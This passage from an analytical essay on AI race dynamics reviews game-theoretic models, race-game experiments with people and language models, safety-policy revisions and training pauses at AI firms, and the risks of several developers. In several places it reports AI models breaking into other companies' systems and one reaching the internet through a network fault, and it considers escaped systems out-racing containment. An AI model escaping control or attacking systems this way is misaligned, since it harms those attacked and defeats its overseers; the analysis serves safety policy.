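| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds 0.61, or about ten and a half months if racing firms would double their profits every year. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09, or less than seven weeks. The limit is higher for more patient firms. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 at a hazard of 0.9 raises it to 1.41. A rate of 3 is extremely impatient, since on this scale a firm would value profit a year away at an eighth of the same profit today. These figures should not guide a real monitoring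 scheme, but they show that the acceptable lag depends heavily on how dangerous the firms think the technology is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. That would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the lag is.

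This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger. The two papers differ in what a firm can do with that knowledge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the older model, describes it as a static game in which chance fixes each team's capability and no team can respond to a rival's choice of safety. Information about capabilities can then only change how many precautions a team drops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms choose their capability, so information about it reveals whether a rival is still pacing, and the other firm can retaliate. A firm also cannot gain speed by dropping precautions, because one safety threshold applies to both. Real companies can both retaliate and drop precautions, so neither model fits them completely.

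*Racing to Ruin* finds that better information can first destroy restraint and then restore it. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival is a type that never stops. Rational firms might all stop at once, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, which undermines the joint stop. Alternatively, one firm might stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes this approach more workable because a rational rival follows sooner.

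In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together can work if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, restraint becomes possible again because stopping first is worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help. Very slow news is dangerous even between firms that know each other to be rational, because racing forever can sustain itself if news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average.

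Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, but not near its end. A leader that can verify its rival is far behind has no reason to hurry, but a rival that learns the leader is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

### Which assumptions do the work?

In Tan's suicide region, firms deploy at the same point however bad the disaster would be, which looks incompatible with a model where a higher hazard makes firms hold back. The models differ mainly in whether one firm can reduce the risk by holding back. In Tan's model it cannot, because its rival deploys anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so a leader that slows to the safety threshold removes the risk until its rival catches up. The rival may also slow down in response.

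In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms also keep earning profits, and either can speed up again if the other cheats. Tan's race ends when one competitor deploys and wins. The loser can no longer retaliate after that, so the threat of resuming the race no longer restrains the winner.

Which model fits AI therefore depends a good deal on how decisive a lead would be. As long as competitors trade places every few months, the repeated contest seems to fit better. If recursive self-improvement made a small lead decisive, Tan's model would be more plausible for the final stage. That stage could also affect earlier ones, because firms that expect it will each want to enter it ahead.

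*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Suppose the true effective hazard is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm would value racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who try to act responsibly may still disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. If each firm independently had a one-in-five chance of underestimating the danger this badly, the chance that at least one did would be 36% with two firms and 67% with five.

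That means the restriction to two firms also matters. *Racing to Ruin* extends its argument for stopping together to any number of firms, but only if each sees the others stop immediately and all know one another to be rational. With more firms, there are more chances that one will not meet these conditions. The new model also leaves out new entrants. A company founded during a slowdown could develop at full speed while the leaders waited for safety to advance, and the leaders would have to hope that it slowed down once it caught up. It might have little to lose from a disaster that ended the leaders' profits.

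The model also treats the speed of safety research, g, as outside anyone's control. In reality, AI companies do much of that research, and a company in a hurry can move people and computing power away from it. Racing would then lower g and raise both cutoffs, making it even harder for firms to stop racing. Pacing alone doesn't solve this, because each firm benefits from a higher threshold regardless of who funds the research. The firms must also agree on where the threshold is, and no one can yet measure how capable a model can safely be.

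Whether a firm holds back also depends on whether waiting removes the danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain in profit from going further falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the existing hazard and λ′ is the rate at which further development raises it. If r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.02, a firm facing an existing hazard of 0.1 stops once the gain is below 0.1, while a firm facing a hazard of 0.5 continues until the gain is below about 0.033. A firm already facing severe risk has less future to protect, so it cares less about adding to the risk. On this account, restraint has to begin before the technology becomes very dangerous.

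### Self-preservation, reputation and customers

People argued that self-interest could lead rivals to hold back long before anyone derived these cutoffs. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not a classic arms race, because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that sprinting may break the ice, but that someone else might sprint anyway, and less carefully. Grace argued that sprinting may be the worst choice even for the person who sprints.

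Grace is right that having rivals doesn't make a race inevitable, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives conditions under which holding back is the best move. But in her thin ice analogy, a cautious person still drowns if Bob, the rival, breaks the ice. Caution makes sense if Bob will copy it, or if it makes the ice safer for long enough to justify losing ground. Grace herself relies on coordination rather than private caution. She says that the parties can talk, make commitments and check them, and lobby governments for rules. She also notes that researchers and investors may care about beating a competitor far more than the public does. The analogy covers only disasters that kill the developers too.

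Amodei's "race to the top" relies on reputation. In the second of his essays on pacing, which thezvi quotes, he says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

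This could plausibly spread practices that recruits can see and competitors can easily copy, such as publishing a safety report. It is less likely to spread long delays, because a company that delays loses revenue and may lose its place at the frontier. The signal is also imperfect because, as thezvi observes, applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. His larger objection is that the best current practice may still be woefully inadequate, in which case getting everyone to copy it would not make AI safe. Anthropic also keeps developing more capable models while it sets its example, which gives competitors a reason to speed up. Amodei says in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

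Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, trusts the market more. In September 2026 he wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* (2026). He expects trust to become one of the main differences between competing products. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) places him close to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can", in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

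Customers punish some failures. If an agent spoils one task in a hundred, a business that gives it a thousand tasks will see about ten failures and can switch to a better one. Competition should therefore make agents less likely to delete files, ignore instructions or leak their users' data. But customers can hardly detect a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a model will cause a disaster, because in nearly every year their experience would be the same as with a model that had no such risk.

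Buyers also care less about harm to others. An agent that helps a thief break into a bank is doing what its user wants. Zuckerberg uses "alignment" to mean that agents are aligned with the people using them, and the market rewards that even when those people intend harm. Some dangers arise before a product has any customers. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, so nobody could have refused to buy them.

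*Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that, besides relying on customers, Zuckerberg points to legal liability, supports independent evaluators and cites Meta's decision to delay a model. He wants laboratories to put most of their computing power into products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and says that Meta has committed to this. If competitors did the same, it could slow the most dangerous part of the race. But each would want to know that the others were keeping to the commitment, and customers cannot see how a company divides its computing power.

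Liability covers harms that customers ignore, because a company may have to pay people who never bought its product. It works best for disasters after which courts still function and the company can pay. Tan proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. Even a sum too small to cover the damage would help. In his model, with the figures used earlier, a liability of 50 raises the value at which firms deploy from 10 to 22.5, still far below the 60 at which deployment is worth its joint risk.

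Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and thezvi agrees that liability alone is not enough. Liability law also binds every competitor, so a company that takes more care because its rivals face the same lawsuits already benefits from a form of coordination.

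## Has competition made AI developers less careful?

Researchers have had people play games that simulate the AI race to test whether competitive pressure makes them give up precautions. The companies' own decisions to rewrite safety policies and stop training runs also provide evidence.

### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points within the round. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20%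 chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and players did not know which round would be the last.

Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players who won or tied, but not those who finished behind, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

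These rules imply the following average earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe development earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones, and neither gains by switching to unsafe development throughout. Players still often chose unsafe development at all three levels. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A gambling task that players completed beforehand also didn't predict who would take risks in the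 race.

In analyses the researchers had not planned, the rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes players less careful, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to stay unsafe.

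The experiment cannot show that having an opponent made players less careful, because every player had one. Unsafe development paid more in each round, even without counting the prize, so someone playing alone might have chosen it too. Giving some players the same task without an opponent would settle the question. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant, but still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure.

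The game also differs from a race to build AGI in that its loser is safe, whereas coming second in that race would not protect a developer from a catastrophe. When the maximum risk in the game is 90% and the rival is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind but keeps 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for a player who is unsafe throughout.

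### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with the human players in the same two-player race. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
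| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Players differed in ways these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, which is roughly how to earn the most according to the earnings table. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe throughout. At each level of risk, individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while each model stayed within a comparatively narrow range. So a model whose average is close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, doesn't necessarily play like a person.

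The models' caution in this game also depended partly on how their instructions were written. Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of a company executive's appetite for risk, and the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious.

The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Several of the seven models in the main comparison are also small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models.

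Pham and colleagues also tried races with more players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. One might expect a steady rise from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which fragmentation pushes firms towards speed, but the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of that model.

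At most, these games suggest that one player's unsafe choice can lead the other to choose unsafely too, even when the risk is high. A real developer has lawyers, regulators and employees who may object, and it decides over months with far more at stake than a few points. It can also talk to its rivals, which the players could not do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

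Anthropic's reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

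This is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety promise because of its rivals. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, much as a firm in an assurance game goes fast because it expects the other firm to do the same.

The older promise was also less firm than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this exception to any competitor that was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also note that the 2026 revision weakened future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model,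 but lowered none already in place.

They say the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if others did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Fernández Domingos and Han include two similar strategies in a model of their race game. In one, a player starts safe and then copies the rival. In the other, the player starts unsafe and then does the same. Two players who start safe stay safe for the whole race, while two who start unsafe stay unsafe, even though each would have copied a safe rival.

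The comparison is rough, because Anthropic still makes some unconditional commitments, but its stronger ones are conditional. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor about to have one has contained the risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race between secretive companies, which is where most of the models predict the greatest pressure. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The section on competitors was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

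In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause in its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

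The first condition is weaker than it sounds. Once one dangerous system is available to everybody, a second adds less risk than it would have added alone, so the condition becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards. The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw competitive pressure and decided in advance how far it might weaken its safeguards in response, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened any.

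Other changes could reflect haste, but the companies explain them differently. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the full definition it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

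Changes to testing are just as hard to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, while continuing slower examinations by experts. Neither company mentioned competitors in its explanation. Automation may let a company test more often, but it may also let a company in a hurry spend less time examining its models.

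### Companies that slowed down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without any agreement requiring it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that at the start of August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*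 that the affected work would wait for as long as it took to meet the new requirements.

Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks at around the same time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If the two pauses overlapped, each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

OpenAI called two more halts in September. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. On the 28th, it halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the date and the reason). In November, OpenAI acknowledged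 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

These decisions are evidence against the view that no developer can slow down while its rivals continue. But most of them followed break-ins by the developers' own models, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, or signs that a model could not be trusted. A company that lets such a model loose again can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In terms of the two-firm example, D, the company's own loss from an accident, had become large and obvious. We can therefore learn little from the pauses about how a company treats a danger that has not yet embarrassed it, or one that would mainly harm other people.

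The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. It had also held back new frontier models from general release. During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

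According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The testing organisation METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that measure, stopping all work for six weeks now would give up about as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks a year earlier. Delaying one pretraining run gives up less progress, since other research continues.

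Anthropic's second measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, has attracted more scorn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that nobody will be able to stop AI after six more generations of models. Six waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, because Anthropic's staff and older models can keep working during each one. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if its competitors do not.

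Amodei had said when he announced the wait that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it, Reuters reported. That defends the wait as a first step, but by Häggström's arithmetic it still gains little time. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days if the law imposes it on every frontier developer. Over six generations, that would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for.

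The same person, looking at the same technology in the same month, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, while his company, Anthropic, accepts 14 days by itself. This four- to sixfold difference is the closest thing in the record to a measure of how much less cautious a company is when it acts alone. Some of the difference may instead exist because the longer wait is only a recommendation, while Anthropic has to observe the shorter one.

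### Competition or something else?

Reuters attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors as well as to the race. The two are easy to confuse because investors often want a company to release models so that it stays ahead. A monopolist could face investor pressure too, since its investors may also dislike months without a new product. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks when it announced the delay, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's price change cannot isolate the effect of the announcement, but it gives no sign that shareholders punished the company for slowing down.

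Plain error is another possible cause. When Meta's model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test, Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access. A company without competitors could make the same mistake. Competition may still have contributed, if hurried staff checked the settings less carefully or managers put security off until after the next release. Similarly, Anthropic had 18,000 security problems to fix, but that number doesn't show why it hadn't fixed them already.

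Some promises may have been too hard to keep. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, argues that the highest security standard the company had considered is not yet achievable. They also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing it could force a costly pause. A developer with no rivals would have had some of the same incentive, since a pause would have cost it revenue too.

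To show that competition makes developers less careful, a researcher would need a case where competition changed and other conditions stayed the same. Suppose two similar developers each have a comfortable lead in separate markets, and a court ruling lets a strong competitor into one of them. If the developer facing the new competitor then spent less time testing each model and the other did not, competition would be the likely cause. The researcher would need comparable records of testing time, safety staff and safeguards from before and after the ruling.

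Nobody has a comparison between frontier AI developers that face competition and ones that don't, because there are only a few and they all compete with one another. Competition has also grown as models have become more capable, and a model's capability affects how much testing it needs. When one developer releases a stronger model, the pressure on the others might lead them to test less. But they also learn something from the release about how dangerous such models are, which might lead them to test more.

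Most of the relevant records are private. Companies choose what to publish, and they revise the policies that outsiders judge them by. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, and METR used these to estimate the company's speed. With similar access to several developers over several years, evaluators could record how many days each one spends testing a model and whether that number falls when a rival catches up.

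## When do several independent developers protect against failure?

If competition makes developers less careful, merging them might seem to solve the problem. A common objection is that a merged project would be a single point of failure. This objection applies when the remaining developers could make up for one that fails, just as an airliner can land after losing an engine. But five people carrying candles through a gunpowder store are more dangerous than one, and extra developers likewise add risk if any one of them could cause a catastrophe that the others couldn't contain.

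### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew a similar distinction for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of people's contributions. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many people attempt the same thing and one success is enough for all.

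Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the two rules with a city under attack. If the city has one wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the wall's lowest point, but if it has several walls, its safety depends only on the highest one.

Finding a way to align powerful AI systems is close to a best-shot problem, because one team can find a method and the others can copy it. Getting every developer to use that method is a weakest-link problem if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

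### Five developers, each with a 2% risk

Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of losing control of a powerful system, and that their failures are independent. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the world is safe only if all five succeed. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, almost five times the 2% risk from a single developer. If any developer still in control can contain the damage, a catastrophe happens only if all five fail. The chance of that is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, which is about six million times lower than the risk from a single developer.

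The figure of 3 in a billion is not believable, because it assumes that the developers have no flaw in common. When a shared flaw makes several parts fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes the most widely used way of calculating its effect, the beta-factor model. The model divides each part's failures into those that affect only that part and those that bring down every part at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction that bring down every part.

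If β is one fifth, each developer's 2% consists of a 1.6% risk of its own and a 0.4% risk shared with the others. The chance that all five fail is then about 0.4%, more than a million times the earlier figure. Independent failures add only about one in a billion to that chance, so more developers would make no noticeable difference.

Shared flaws have the opposite effect when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. They lower the total risk from 9.6% to 8.1%, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. The table also includes cases where the world can survive one or two failures but no more.

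| Failures that cause a catastrophe | All risk independent | One fifth of each risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| At least two | 0.38% | 0.65% |
| At least three | 0.008% | 0.40% |
| All five | 3 in a billion | 0.40% |

Most of the protection from having several independent developers depends on the world being able to survive the first failure. If it can, five developers are safer than one in both columns.

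A β of 20% is high by industrial standards. Rausand reports that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 10%. But even a β of 0.5% would raise the chance that all five developers fail to 1 in 10,000.

The model also assumes that either one part fails alone or all of them fail, whereas a real flaw might affect three developers out of five. A shared flaw also doesn't have to cause failures at the same time. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room, which may fail a long time apart. If a flawed training method caused an accident at one company months before it would have caused one elsewhere, the other companies could correct the method if they heard about the accident and the world survived it.

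### Can the others contain a failure?

Other developers might contain some failures and not others. Let u be the chance that they cannot contain a failure that affects only one developer. With β at one fifth, the total risk from five developers is roughly 0.4% + 8% × u. Five developers are therefore safer than one, whose risk is 2%, only if u is below one fifth, meaning that the others can contain more than four out of five isolated failures.

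With n developers, the break-even value of u is about 1/n regardless of β, so ten developers would have to contain nine in ten isolated failures. This assumes that separate developers are each as careful as a merged one would be. If racing doubled each developer's risk to 4%, five developers would have to contain more than 92% of isolated failures to be as safe as a single careful project.

Nobody has measured u for AI. It depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence. If an escaped system breaks into computer networks, other AI systems can help find and close the security holes it uses. If the escaped system helps someone release an engineered virus, a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and well-behaved AI systems elsewhere could only help limit the deaths.

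The speed of the damage matters too. Suppose an escaped system starts with 1% as much computing power as its opponents and doubles that share every week. It would match them in just under seven weeks, so a response that took a month could still work. If it doubled its share every day, it would match them within a week, and a month-long response would come too late.

A large lead makes containment harder because the rivals' systems may be too weak to contain the leader's. If the leader could contain any rival's failure but the rivals couldn't contain the leader's, the total risk would be the leader's 2%, the same as for a single project, and the rivals would add only pressure to hurry. Rivals are a better safeguard when they are close behind, but *Racing to the Precipice* found that, when capabilities are public, developers take the fewest precautions in close races.

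One failure might also cause others. Engineers call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from a common-cause failure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a system can get out of one company and into another. An escaped system might attack other developers in the same way and disable the models they would need to stop it.

### How independent are AI developers?

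Rausand says that looking for the conditions behind common-cause failures means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. AI developers are similar in many ways. They train similar kinds of neural network on much of the same public internet, buy chips from a few suppliers and hire one another's researchers. If they also use the same outside evaluators, a test that misses a dangerous fault at one company will probably miss it at the others.

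People can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Every program passed more than 99% of them, and 23 passed more than 99.9%, but on some cases as many as eight programs failed together. If programs that reliable had failed independently, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million cases would have been less than one in a billion. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

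Testing can hardly rule out joint failures when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in extremely reliable software. If joint failures occurred in 3 of every billion trials, a tester would need more than 300 million trials on average to see one.

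Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies.

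Several developers might catch one another's mistakes before they cause serious harm. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* argues for wide participation in AI research on the grounds that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors. If two inspectors each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw only 4% of the time. But Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. A rival's model may therefore be a poor inspector. Independent inspection also requires access, and competitors who keep their models secret give one another very little.

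Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement comes from the models being alike. Two models with nothing in common will still fail together on a very hard question. When the researchers allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But a second experiment showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' shared mistakes made the questions look hard, so the researchers found almost no excess correlation. They found more when they added models from other companies.

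The reason developers fail together matters little for containment. If every developer's safety method fails on the same hard problem, none of them can rescue the others, even if their models are independent in Jo and colleagues' sense. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy, because different data or training methods may not help if the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

Models from different developers can also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the three are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But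 some of the models' correlation comes from the questions. Two forecasters who each give an event a 50% chance make the same error whatever the outcome, even if they reasoned differently.

These studies make a value of β near zero hard to defend. They cannot give a specific value, however, because exam questions and forecasts don't show how often developers would lose control of their systems together.

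Reliance on one algorithm, or on several very similar ones, is called algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of a single crop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that societies have been resilient because their many institutions fail for unrelated reasons, and that handing decisions to a few similar models leads those institutions to make the same mistakes. It mentions a series of failures at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its own coding agent. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

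*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with farming proves little, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. It mainly examines objections about fairness and the use of information, such as whether one algorithm might shut the same people out of every opportunity. A society might reasonably accept shared errors of that kind but refuse to accept shared errors that could cause a catastrophe.

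Five companies will not necessarily take five different approaches. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases, but standard training often fails to produce this variety unless someone deliberately aims for it.

### When backups make people careless

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could mean less security. One of his reasons was common-mode error, in which an added safeguard becomes a new way for the whole system to fail. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly helping thieves, and one traitor can let them in, ten guards create a risk of about 1% that thieves get inside help.

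Sagan's other reasons were social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to cover for them, and overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

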